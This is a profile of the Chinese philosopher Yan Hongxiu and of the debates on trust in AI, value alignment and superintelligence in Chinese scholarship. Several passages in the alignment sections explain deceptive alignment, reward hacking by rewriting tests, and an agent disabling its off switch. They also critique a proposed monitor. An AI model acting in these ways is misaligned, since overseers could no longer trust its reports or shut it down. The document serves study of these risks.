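# Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀): career and work in the philosophy of technology and AI ethics

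## Education, posts, grants and academic service

Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) is a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who works in the philosophy of technology, the study of what technology is, how it shapes human life and what values it carries. In 2019, Yan published a paper on trustworthy AI in the Chinese journal 理论探索 (*Theoretical Exploration*). Readers interested in AI ethics may also come across Yan's name in the debate on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour agree with human values or intentions.

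Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025), an account of a forum held on 26 April 2025, lists Yan as a professor in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Marxism. Yan spoke there on superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems more capable than the people who oversee them. A Fudan report from July 2026, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers the risks of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field). It lists Yan as an expert adviser and names Yan's university but no school. The two documents are not fully independent, because Yang Qingfeng of Fudan moderated the forum and led the writing of the report.

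Together, the forum account and the adviser list establish one post and one advisory role, but neither includes Yan's degrees, doctoral supervisor, earlier posts or grants.

### Philosophy of technology in Chinese universities

In China, specialists in AI ethics commonly work in schools of Marxism because of the history of the subject, though this may surprise readers from other countries.

Philosophy of technology in China grew out of the "dialectics of nature", a branch of Marxist philosophy that deals with nature and the sciences and takes its name from an unfinished work by Friedrich Engels. Liu (2026), in *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China*, begins the history in June 1956, when the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on the dialectics of nature under Yu Guangyuan. A journal followed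 in October and carried 515 papers over the next ten years. Liu cites two short papers from early 1957 as representative of the field's beginnings. Qian Xuesen, the engineer who founded engineering cybernetics, wrote one on how to join theory to practice in the technical sciences. Chen Changshu, whom Liu regards as the founder of the Chinese field, wrote the other. He urged philosophers to pay attention to technical design and experiment as well as to the basic sciences, and to master at least one science or technology.

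Scholars at the Harbin Institute of Technology analysed machine tools built from interchangeable blocks in terms of "internal contradictions". They first presented the work at a national symposium in Harbin, where participants agreed to extend the dialectics of nature beyond mathematics, physics and chemistry to engineering, agriculture and medicine. In November 1960 they published it as a newspaper article. Mao Zedong took a great interest in the article, the Communist Party's journal *Red Flag* reprinted it, and the scholars wrote a sequel at Mao's invitation. Chinese philosophy of technology therefore had a practical focus and used Marxist terms well before it became a discipline.

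Chen drew up a programme for the philosophy of technology in 1983, after Chinese journals had spent several years introducing foreign work on the subject. Chen defined the discipline as the study of the general laws by which people transform nature, and wanted Marxism to guide it. The programme contained eight groups of problems, including how science relates to technology, what standards to judge a technology by, and what part human beings play in technical activity. It also discussed values, distinguishing the economic value of technology from its social value, which covered military, medical and environmental effects, and from its value to science.

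Liu dates the discipline proper from November 1985, when scholars held the first national conference on philosophy of technology in Chengdu and decided to form a specialist group within the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature. Universities placed the subject within "philosophy of science and technology", which is still the usual name of the degree field. A 1988 textbook edited by Huang Shunji included a separate part on technology. A second textbook, in 1991, divided the field into the ontology, epistemology and value theory of science and technology (what they are, how they yield knowledge and what they are worth). Liu says teachers still follow this division. Northeastern University in Shenyang began doctoral training with philosophy of technology as a main field in 1993. In 1999 Chen published the first systematic Chinese treatise on the subject.

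The books from Northeastern's doctoral programme show how the field's interests changed. Five of the ten volumes in the first set, published between 2001 and 2003, dealt with technological innovation, mostly in firms. Later sets covered alienation, ethical limits on technology, whether people can control it, and foreign philosophers such as Andrew Feenberg and Don Ihde. According to Liu, Chinese scholars since 2015 have concentrated on AI and related technologies, and on a return to Marx. The technology topics include value alignment, algorithmic justice and the moral status of machines, while the work on Marx focuses on his writing about machinery in *Capital* and its manuscripts.

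Liu has a stake in this second development, as a professor in a school of Marxism at Qufu Normal University. He closes by calling on his colleagues to restore the Marxist tradition, so his description of the trend is partly a recommendation. His history also draws heavily on the north-east because, as he explains in a note, only Northeastern's doctoral series offered a systematic run of books to analyse. Yan does not appear in the history, which is better evidence for the setting in which Yan works than for Yan's standing in the field.

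A more practical reason for the link with schools of Marxism is teaching. These schools run the political theory courses that Chinese universities require, which for graduate students in science and engineering include an introduction to the dialectics of nature. People with a doctorate in philosophy of science and technology are obvious candidates to teach that introduction. Guo Hanyu, for example, took such a doctorate at Tsinghua University and became an assistant professor in Shenzhen University's School of Marxism in June 2023 (Shenzhen University, *Teacher's demeanor*). Yan Ping (晏萍), an associate professor in Dalian University of Technology's School of Marxism, works in philosophy of science and technology (Dalian University of Technology, 2022) and has published on responsible innovation. Yan Ping and Yan Hongxiu are different people, whose surnames are different Chinese characters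 but are both spelled "Yan" in English.

Scholars in these schools also write on the questions Yan is known for. In *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, Wang and Liu, both of the College of Marxism at Xi'an Jiaotong University, argue that what people call trust in AI is essentially reliance on its expected performance, and that it can turn into a false sense of security. (This is Liu Yufei, not Liu Baojie, the historian of the field.) Their argument draws on theories of responsibility and of human control over machines, and nothing in their summary of it is specifically Marxist. The name of a school is therefore a poor guide to its scholars' work, and Yan's post alone does not show that Yan approaches AI from a Marxist position.

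### School of Marxism or School of Humanities

Some descriptions place Yan in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Humanities instead. That school has a Department of Philosophy, which the university's website lists beside the departments of history and of Chinese language and literature. *Curriculum Vitae* (Huang, 2024) lists Yuanfan Huang as an associate professor there. Someone who knew only that Yan was a philosopher at the university could easily assume that Yan belonged to this department.

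The School of Marxism is the better-supported affiliation for Yan in April 2025, because Fudan University's account is dated and Fudan hosted Yan as a speaker. The account does not show when Yan joined the school or whether Yan worked elsewhere in the university before that. The adviser list that Yang and colleagues gave in July 2026 names only the university, so it does not show whether Yan was still at the school. A description of Yan as a member of the School of Humanities could therefore be a mistake, or it could be correct for another period.

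### Grants and the National Social Science Fund

Chinese philosophers seek research money chiefly from the National Social Science Fund, the main state fund for the humanities and social sciences. Both winning a grant and the category of the grant matter a good deal in a scholar's career. In the yearly competition, general projects are the ordinary grants, key projects provide more money and prestige, and youth projects are for applicants below an age limit. The fund also has a category for books that are already largely written. Major projects rank above all of these. The fund publishes a list of topics for major projects, and research teams bid for a topic under a lead scholar.

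The project number usually indicates the category. Liu, for example, wrote his history with grant 23BZX101, which was for a philosophical study of value-sensitive design in AI (design that takes human values into account from the start). Here 23 stands for 2023, B marks a general project, and ZX is short for *zhexue*, the Chinese word for philosophy. A key project in philosophy would have an A instead, and a youth project a C. Major projects normally have the letters ZD.

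The National Social Science Fund of China's *2025年国家社科基金重大项目招标选题* (2025), the list of major-project topics open to bids that year, has 317 entries. Fourteen have artificial intelligence in the title, on subjects ranging from copyright and the labour market to deepfakes in criminal justice. Topic 25, the value alignment of generative AI, appears among philosophical topics, directly after the ethics of intellectual property and the aesthetics of AI-made content. The safety of AI-generated content comes two hundred places later, among topics on politics and government. This order suggests that the fund treats alignment as a question for philosophers and the policing of AI content as one for political scientists.

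Topic 8 on the same list is the present-day development of the Marxist view of science and technology, so both directions Liu describes had a major project on offer in 2025. The list contains only topics, not bidders or winners, so it does not show which team won topic 25 and provides no grounds for linking that project to Yan.

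## From technology and values to trust in AI

Yan's earliest confirmed publication is a 2019 paper on trustworthy AI, 可信任：人工智能伦理未来图景的一种有效描绘 (roughly, "Trustworthiness: An Effective Picture of the Future of AI Ethics"), in *Theoretical Exploration* (no. 4, pp. 38–42). No confirmed publication shows whether she worked first on technology and values in general or on data ethics. *On Value Alignment from the View of Trust* (Yan 2024) lists her affiliation as a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University for research on the digital future and value. This affiliation is consistent with an interest in technology and values but does not show when that interest began.

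The title of the 2019 paper gives its subject and a broad claim, but Yan's premises and reasoning remain unconfirmed. The first word of the title, *kexinren*, joins the Chinese word for trust to a prefix similar to the English "-able". It can mean either that people are able to trust something or that it deserves their trust. Philosophers disagree about whether trust in AI is possible, while engineers and regulators mostly ask what would make a system deserve it. The title also does not specify whether the trustworthy party is the AI system or the people who build and run it.

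### Trustworthiness in AI guidelines

In the same year, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which drew much attention to the term. Whether Yan was responding to the guidelines is unknown. In *Trust in AI Ethics*, Reinhardt (2023) reviewed about 120 such documents from governments, companies and other bodies. Their writers connected trustworthiness with transparency, reliability, security, fairness, privacy, human oversight, compliance with the law and sustainable development, but no principle appeared in all the documents. They also disagreed about whom or what to trust. Some meant researchers and developers, and a smaller number meant the machines.

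A term as broad as "trustworthy" is hard to apply. For example, privacy rules may prevent a developer from collecting the medical data needed to check whether a system treats all patients equally well. Telling the developer to make the system "trustworthy" does not help them choose between privacy and equal treatment, and Reinhardt found that the guidelines rarely discuss such conflicts. Anyone who wants trustworthiness to describe AI ethics as a whole has to explain how to resolve them. Reinhardt was criticizing the guidelines, not replying to Yan.

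Reinhardt also objects that the guidelines confuse trust with trustworthiness. People often trust those who do not deserve it and distrust those who do, so a company may build a trustworthy system that nobody wants to use. Similarly, Hu, Chen and Liu (2024) report in *The Trust Construction of Large Language Models* that Chinese firms had done a good deal of technical work on trustworthy AI, yet public trust had not risen noticeably. They want trust in language models, such as ChatGPT, to rest on effective oversight, which implies that raising trust is worthwhile only where people have good grounds for it.

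### What accuracy figures can justify

Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will perform as it has before. Trust, on many accounts, also involves expecting the other party to honour a commitment or show goodwill. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction in 1986. People can rely on an accurate clock, but they trust only those they believe have some goodwill towards them.

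To illustrate the difference, suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to diagnose a disease from scans. The system is right in 95 per cent of cases overall, but in only 70 per cent of cases among patients who also have a rare genetic condition, who make up 2 per cent of the total. Out of 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition, and the system misdiagnoses 60 of them. The other 440 of its 500 errors are among the remaining 9,800 patients, for whom it is right about 95.5 per cent of the time. If the developers brought the rare group up to the same level, the overall figure would rise from 95 to only about 95.5 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would have little reason to do the work.

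The weakness is also easy to miss in testing. A trial with 1,000 patients would include about 20 from the rare group. If the system diagnosed 14 of them correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy in that group would run from about 46 to 88 per cent, so the trial would suggest a problem without showing how serious it was.

If nothing else is known about a patient from the same population, it is reasonable to expect the system's diagnosis to be correct 95 per cent of the time. For a patient with the rare condition, the figure is 70 per cent. Whether to use the system then depends on the alternative. If doctors working alone diagnose 60 per cent of such patients correctly, relying on the system is still reasonable, provided that its mistakes are no more harmful than theirs. If the doctors are right 80 per cent of the time, it is not. This kind of reliance does not require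 the system to care about anybody.

Patients trust the hospital when they depend on what it will do with the figures. They may expect it to look for groups the system serves badly, tell those patients and send them to a specialist. If the hospital knows about the 70 per cent and keeps quiet, it betrays the trust of a patient with the rare condition, even if she relies on the system and gets a correct diagnosis.

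A patient who learns of the concealment can complain that the hospital broke an obligation to her, but she could not sensibly make that complaint against a clock. A sceptic could argue that trust in the hospital is still only reliance, since patients predict its conduct from its record of honesty. That record is evidence, but prediction alone does not account for the obligation.

Doctors and patients are also in different positions. *Human-Machine Coupling*, a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, distinguishes trust between doctor and machine from trust between patient and machine. In the invented hospital, a doctor might know the figure for the rare group while the patient knows only that the doctor recommends the system. Xu (2020), in *基于“医患信任”理论的医疗 AI 可信度问题的探讨*, a paper on medical AI and trust between doctors and patients, argues that patients' trust in doctors cannot justify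 trust in medical AI, because the two have entirely different bases. Xu is answering a common defence of systems whose workings nobody can explain, which holds that doctors often diagnose by intuition they cannot explain either, and patients trust them anyway.

### The objection that people can only rely on AI

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, Wang and Liu argue that trust in AI is reliance, which follows if trust requires goodwill and AI systems have none. They defend this view against two earlier attempts to define trust without referring to feelings or consciousness.

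In 2003, Maj Tuomela and Solveig Hofmann proposed that trust could be broken down into conditions that a computer program can represent. In the fullest form of trust, one party concludes that another will do something because it believes that the other is able to do it, that a social norm requires it, and that the other willingly accepts the norm. Tuomela and Hofmann distinguished this from predictive trust, which is a judgement about how likely the behaviour is, and from predictive reliance, which requires only that the benefit outweigh the risk. A program that represents these beliefs models the party that trusts, but it does not settle whether a machine could be the trusted party, because the machine would have to accept a norm.

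Mariarosaria Taddeo later described "e-trust" as a stable relation between people and technical systems, based on transparency, reliable operation and evidence that users can check. Wang and Liu object that this is reliance rather than trust, since a well-documented system, like an accurate clock, has no goodwill. They agree with Charles Ess that AI lacks the emotion, moral will and body that trust requires. Ess also warns that people who talk of trusting a machine may expect too much of it and overlook the humans responsible.

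The argument is sound if Baier is right about goodwill. Critics of the "only reliance" view mostly question whether trust between two people is the right model. He Li (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee?*, thinks this model has misled both sides because it focuses on the person who trusts. He Li would start instead with the qualities that make an AI system worthy of trust. This avoids the question of whether a machine can have goodwill, but a sceptic can reply that qualities such as accuracy and robustness only make a system reliable. To answer this, He Li would need to identify at least one quality that matters for trust but not for reliance.

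Liu Guangming (2024), in *Three Research Paths on the Trust Relationship between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people cannot trust AI in the way they trust one another. Liu also rejects simplifying the definition of trust until machines qualify, because this hides what is essential to trust. Liu proposes instead that people may trust AI indirectly, in a way that depends on direct trust elsewhere. In the hospital example, a patient's trust in the system might depend on her trust in the doctors who chose it. If she discovered that they had hidden the 70 per cent figure, she would have reason to stop trusting both the doctors and the system, although the system itself had not changed.

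Huang Weiwen (2025) takes up a legal version of the dispute in *算法信任的法律性质*, on the legal nature of trust in algorithms. Huang argues that the law should protect the special relation of entrusting that arises as an algorithm's provider and its user deal with each other, rather than the user's feeling of trust or the trustworthiness of the algorithm as such. This keeps the idea of obligation without treating the software as a moral being. It is the most practical of these answers, since a court can hold a provider to a duty.

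Reinhardt has a different objection to replacing trust with reliance. In a lecture reported by the University of Passau, she argued that focusing on reliability alone is not an adequate response to AI, and that trust must also be understood as a political emotion. A patient may have no say in whether her hospital uses AI, and her attitude to that decision involves more than an estimate of the error rate.

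Psychologists can study such attitudes without deciding whether they are justified. In *The Dynamics of Human Trust in AI from the Instrumental and Value Perspectives*, Song and Hu (2026) divide trust in AI into instrumental trust and value trust. They set out to build a questionnaire that measures both and to track how each changes over time. Evidence that people have value trust in AI would not refute Wang and Liu, who accept that people attribute goodwill to machines but consider this a mistake.

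### Meaningful human control

The mistake matters to Wang and Liu because a long run of good results makes users less watchful, and a friendly voice or a show of sympathy can make doubt harder still. For example, in the invented hospital, a doctor who used the system on 500 patients would see about ten with the rare condition and about three misdiagnoses among them, alongside some 22 errors in everyone else, so her own experience would give her little warning that the system does worse on that condition.

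When harm follows, responsibility may be hard to assign. Designers, data scientists, hospitals and regulators each contribute a small part, and a system that continues to learn may behave in ways that none of them could predict. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. Wang and Liu try to close it with the theory of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. The theory does not require a person to direct every action of a system, and instead sets two conditions:

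- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people concerned in the situation.
- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace the system's behaviour and its results back to at least one person with a proper moral and technical understanding of it.

To meet the tracking condition, designers would state where a system should and should not operate, as well as where it can. A medical system would show how uncertain each result is, what its training data left out and which patients it is suitable for. The hospital's system would then carry a warning about the rare condition or refuse those cases. Wang and Liu also recommend inferring people's goals from their behaviour, so that the system pursues what they intend. This is much harder than adding a warning, because behaviour is often a poor guide to what people value.

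For tracing, hospitals would keep records of the training data, the model version and the circumstances of each use, so that an investigator could find the human decisions behind an error. Wang and Liu add a principle from Frank Flemisch and colleagues: nobody should bear more responsibility than their authority allows, or have more authority than their ability supports. A doctor who has seen only the 95 per cent figure does not know enough to recognise the risky cases, so blaming her for accepting a wrong result would break the principle, even if the hospital had given her the authority to overrule the system.

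Wang and Liu argue for these measures from theory and illustrate them with medicine and self-driving cars, but they do not test whether the measures reduce misplaced confidence. A warning helps only if someone has already found the weakness, and a complete record may identify the person responsible after the harm is done. Reinhardt suggests institutionalised distrust, such as compulsory audits and monitoring, which addresses undiscovered weaknesses more directly because an auditor would have to search for groups that the system serves badly.

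Wang and Liu conclude that human control can turn reliance into a moral relation between people and machines. But nearly all the duties they describe belong to designers, hospitals and regulators, and the machine still lacks the goodwill that they say trust requires. Their argument therefore supports trust in the people who control a system better than it supports trust in the system.

Wang and Liu do not cite Yan, and Yan has published no confirmed reply to them. Yan's 2024 paper, published two years before theirs, comes closest to an answer. In it, she treats human beings as the beginning and end of any chain of trust between people and machines. This view is close to Wang and Liu's, although she still uses the word "trust" where they would often say "reliance".

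## Value alignment and superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Yan published at least three papers on alignment in 2024 and 2025. Her 2024 paper on value alignment and trust connects the subject with her earlier work on trustworthy AI. That year she and Li Yang also published 探寻欺骗性价值对齐的应对逻辑：从“意图”到“共生” (roughly, "Responding to Deceptive Value Alignment: From 'Intention' to 'Symbiosis'"). A 2025 paper with Song Shengnan is about building embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot) by aligning cognition, language and values together.

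Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, cite both joint papers. They cite Yan and Li for the observation that people have adapted to new technology more often than the reverse. They cite Yan and Song when extending alignment beyond values to a machine's grasp of physical laws, its understanding of human concepts and its ability to communicate. For example, even a household robot with good values, if told to put a baby's bottle somewhere warm, would need to know how hot an oven gets and what the speaker means by "warm". Neither citation settles whose values the robot should follow when people disagree, and Yan's answer is unconfirmed.

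An AI system is deceptively aligned if it appears to share its trainers' goals while pursuing others. For example, a programming assistant might report security flaws when it detects a test and ignore them otherwise. Its trainers see only the good behaviour and reward it, so they may also be rewarding its skill at spotting tests. Ji (2025), in *Deceptive Alignment & Thinking Monitor in LLMs*, compares a language model to a spring. Training on vast amounts of text gives the model a resting position, and the much smaller amount of alignment training stretches it away from there, so it tends to return. The comparison explains relapse better than deception, since a spring behaves the same way whether or not anybody is watching. Ji suggests monitoring the model's written reasoning and developing scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check. Deception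 also matters for trust, because if a system behaves well only when observed, its good record is weak evidence of how it will behave otherwise.

In *Alignment and AI Safety*, a set of undated lecture slides, Yan asks what people are really doing when they pursue alignment. She cites a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on how machines can be both effective and dangerous. She also quotes his fear that a person confined to one endlessly repeated function would not even make a good ant. That remark concerns what a mechanised society does to people rather than whether machines obey them. The slides list Yan as an adviser on AI governance to the Pujiang National Laboratory.

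### Four ways alignment can fail

In her talk at Fudan University in April 2025, Yan asked how, and how far, people should align with artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as a person in most fields). She named four kinds of failure, which Fudan lists without her explanations or examples. The terms have fairly settled meanings in the field, although the English translation is loose in places.

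"Defects of training models" could mean flaws in how developers train a model or flaws in the models they use to train it. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the people who rated the sample answers liked long and confident ones, the reward model will score such answers highly, and the chatbot will learn to be long-winded and overconfident.

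"Reward deception" is probably what English writers call reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a programming agent's reward might be the share of ten tests that its program passes. An honest repair that passes eight tests scores 0.8, but an agent that can rewrite the tests so that they always pass scores 1.0 without repairing anything. Training then reinforces the cheating.

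Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. *Reward hacking triggers emergent misalignment through self-concept shifts*, a short online comment on the research, highlights the finding that telling the model cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour. A possible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions comes to act like a rule-breaker in general, while one that has permission does not. This permission does not stop the cheating itself, so developers still have to repair their tests. Sun and Wang begin their paper with a related result from February 2025, when Betley and colleagues gave apparently well-aligned models narrow extra training on computer code and the models then misbehaved on a wide range of subjects.

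An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. In a video game, for example, an agent might be rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. Collecting the coin and running to the right earn the same reward throughout training, so training on those levels does not determine which goal the agent learns. If a designer then moves the coin to the left, the agent may keep running right instead of turning towards it. More varied levels would fix this example, but developers cannot vary everything that might later matter.

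Instrumental convergence means that different goals lead to the same subgoals. An agent that designs medicines and an agent that schedules trains would both benefit from more computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone turns it off. Suppose an agent is certain to succeed unless someone shuts it down, and the chance of a shutdown is 10 per cent. Disabling the off switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, whatever its goal.

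In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia (2025) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that would weaken this incentive. Russell wants machines to pursue human preferences, remain uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine could treat an attempt to turn it off as evidence that it was about to do something unwanted. This benefit lasts only while the machine is uncertain. If it became confident but wrong about what people want, it would again have a reason to resist being turned off.

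The heading of Fudan's account of Yan's talk describes superalignment as "a dynamic alliance instead of a rigid equation", but the account does not explain the phrase. The phrase may mean that people and machines should keep adjusting to each other because no fixed formula can capture human values. It is not enough to show that Yan regards machines as partners with values of their own.

### Disagreement at the Fudan forum

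Some of the other speakers rejected the assumptions behind Yan's question. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University of China, called superintelligence research a "dangerous fantasy" and AGI a marketing ploy. He said that using AGI to solve existing problems was like putting out a fire with gunpowder, because AGI is itself an unsolved problem. He wanted AI to grow within limits, with a focus on controllable systems that serve people. His approach still requires alignment, because programming agents can cheat on their tests long before they become superintelligent, and designers have to deal with such failures to make a system controllable.

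Young E. Rhee, a philosopher at Dongguk University in South Korea, questioned the theory that a superintelligence, hostile or not, would eliminate humanity for the sake of efficiency. The theory usually depends on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Rhee argued from embodied cognition, the view that intelligence develops through a body's interaction with its surroundings. On this view, goals come from lived experience, and a superintelligence would remain subject to material limits.

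If Rhee is right, a highly intelligent machine is unlikely to have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. But her argument is much less reassuring about instrumental convergence, because a machine with a body needs energy and repairs, which gives it its own reasons to compete for resources. Xia also starts from embodied cognition and concludes that embodied machines could threaten human survival.

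### Value symbiosis and reverse value alignment

Xia, who works on the philosophy of cognitive science at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, thinks writers on alignment confuse two situations. Limited AI fails because it is not clever enough to understand what people mean, whereas a superintelligence might understand perfectly and still pursue its own goals instead. He uses the term "value alignment" only for limited AI and "value symbiosis" when discussing superintelligence.

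Xia's diagnosis of limited AI relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's point that speakers mean more than they literally say. For example, someone who asks for water also means that the house should not be flooded. Xia doubts that developers can give a machine all this common sense, much of which consists of skills, or that the machine could work out quickly enough which parts matter.

He illustrates the difficulty with Daniel Dennett's story of a robot sent to fetch a battery from a room containing a time bomb. Both are on the same trolley, and the robot wheels them out together. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but it is still considering irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes. They then build a third robot that sorts relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time before it finishes.

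Xia submitted his paper in March 2024, and this part of it has dated quickly. AI agents now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires them to infer much that their instructions leave out. An agent that rewrites its own tests may have inferred that nobody wanted it to. Xia also treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips, as a machine that misunderstands its instructions. But a superintelligence could work out what its makers meant and still have no motive to act on it.

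Xia's moral objections do not depend on the state of the technology. He argues that people disagree about values and that values change over time, citing Liu Yongmou's January 2024 newspaper article "AI Alignment Is a Dangerous Attempt". If developers made every machine follow one set of values, they could entrench the dominant values and increase the power of whoever operates the machines.

To give machines real understanding, Xia would build them with vulnerable bodies. He follows researchers who argue that things matter to living creatures because their survival is never secure. Machines of this kind would form values of their own, and he proposes two principles for living with them:

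- *Mutual benefit*: people and machines should each depend on the other's flourishing. They could occupy different places, with machines in deserts, for example, and have complementary skills, with people producing the electricity that machines use.
- *Mutual recognition*: each side should accept that the other has worth in itself as well as usefulness. Machines would need some capacity for empathy and some experience in common with people.

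A superintelligence could presumably learn to run power stations. Xia sees this danger and says designers should not let machines control the production of every resource or become more versatile than people. The mutual benefit he describes therefore depends on human control over what machines can do. Recognition raises a similar problem, because making a powerful machine respect people's worth is very close to what others call value alignment. Xia's aim of respect between different values is more modest than the aim of identical values, but designers would still have to make the machines respectful.

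Sun and Wang, both of Southeast University in Nanjing, worry about reverse value alignment, which they define as a shift from AI adopting human values to people adopting the values of AI. It begins with deception, when people accept a system that only looks aligned. People then give up some of their authority over values, for example by phrasing their questions, and eventually their thoughts, to suit the machine. In the last stage, AI-like ways of thinking take priority in society, even though no machine planned it.

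Yan and Li's observation about people adapting to technology supports the middle of this account but not the end. People who learned to type short phrases into search engines did not necessarily change their moral views. Sun and Wang offer philosophical arguments and examples, but no measurements of people's values before and after they use AI. Comparing the values of regular AI users with those of similar people who do not use AI would test the claim more directly.

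As a remedy, Sun and Wang propose treating AI as a second subject beside humanity, giving it a body through which to learn human values, and having designers limit its lifespan, abilities, resources and social influence. One proposed tool is a decay function, which gradually reduces a system's capacity. If a system's permitted computing power halved every year, it would have one eighth of the original amount after three years. An advanced system would have the usual instrumental reason to remove such a limit, so the limit would work only if the system was already controllable or willing to accept it. The equality between the two subjects would also be limited, since humans would decide when AI expires. Sun and Wang say that this equality exists only at the level of ideas.

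Yan shares some vocabulary and interests with both papers. She and Li wrote about "symbiosis" in 2024, after Xia had submitted his paper but before it appeared in January 2025, and her paper with Song discusses embodiment, as both papers do. On the standing of machines, however, her confirmed view is more centred on human beings. If trust has to begin and end with people, as she holds in her 2024 paper, a machine can be a link in a chain of trust but not an equal party at the end of it. That is hard to combine with Xia's recognition of machines for their own sake, and it gives little support to Sun and Wang's second subject.

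### The Fudan reports on superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng, who moderated the 2025 forum, also released a report there, *ASI: Minority Report*. Yang (2025) argued that superintelligence was becoming a real problem, although few people yet accepted this. Yan's part in the report is unclear. The Fudan Development Institute names her as a co-publisher with Yang and Liu Yongmou, but its catalogue entry names only Yang, followed by "etc." The bibliography of Fudan's July 2026 report on superintelligence lists her as the third author of *ASI*.

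Yan was one of nine expert advisers to the July 2026 report, which a separate group of twelve people wrote. Its biographical notes list her as chief expert of a major Ministry of Education project on the philosophical foundations of the digital future and data ethics, deputy director of the Chinese Association for Ethics' committee on the ethics of science and technology, and a vice-president of the Shanghai Society for Dialectics of Nature. Being listed as an adviser does not show that someone agrees with the report, since Liu Yongmou is also listed.

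Yang and colleagues argue in the July report that the usual method of identifying AI dangers, estimating their likelihood and controlling them will fail for superintelligence. They propose the idea of "spherical risk", based on the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory that people become who they are within shared spaces, from intimate "bubbles" to whole societies. They locate this risk in the relationship between a person and a machine, which can gradually change what the person believes and wants.

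Their main case is the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and took his own life two months later. His father has sued Google. The case is a serious reason to study long relationships with chatbots, but it cannot show what is special about superintelligence because it involved an existing system. It also does not show that such risks cannot be measured. Researchers could estimate how often chatbots encourage self-harm in long conversations, and companies could test changes that might reduce it.

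Yang and colleagues propose replacing one-way alignment with "intelligent-contract ethics", under which people and machines would agree on terms that both could revise. Fudan University's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026), an account of a related April report, calls the relationship "negotiable, revisable, and open to sustainable adjustment". The idea resembles the "dynamic alliance" in the heading of Yan's talk, but Yang proposed contractual ethics at the same forum, so the resemblance is not evidence that the idea came from her.

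The July report includes a design for putting the contract into practice. Software would monitor an AI system for "ethical friction" by comparing it with a reference model as both process the same text. For each token, roughly a word or part of a word, the software takes the negative logarithm of the probability each model assigned to it, then subtracts the reference model's figure from the system's. It adds up these differences, and when the total passes a threshold (0.5 in the sample code), the system stops for an audit.

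This measures surprise, which is a poor substitute for moral difficulty. If the system gives each token a probability of 10 per cent and the reference model gives it 11 per cent, each token adds about 0.095 (with natural logarithms), and the sixth takes the total past 0.5, even if the text is a harmless recipe. A request for help with fraud might add nothing, because both models could give its tokens the same probabilities. Yang and colleagues set a target of catching at least 90 per cent of ethical conflicts, but they report no trial of the method.

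When the audit finds contradictory duties, the software would use a logic with four values: true, false, both and neither. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Marking a statement as "both" prevents this and allows the system to pass the conflict to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. In one of the report's examples, a machine must enter a private home to save a life but must also stay out to respect the occupant's privacy. If it waits for the committee, the person inside may die, so waiting amounts to choosing privacy. Rules agreed in advance would work better in an emergency.

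Yang and colleagues also imagine an "ethicist AI" that would interpret the contract and summon the parties to revise it. Each superintelligence would have one vote, the same as a person who has refused all technological enhancement. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence would have no reason to obey because people could not enforce it. But people could not enforce a contract with equal votes either. Before anyone could rely on the contract, developers would have to make the superintelligence want to keep its word.
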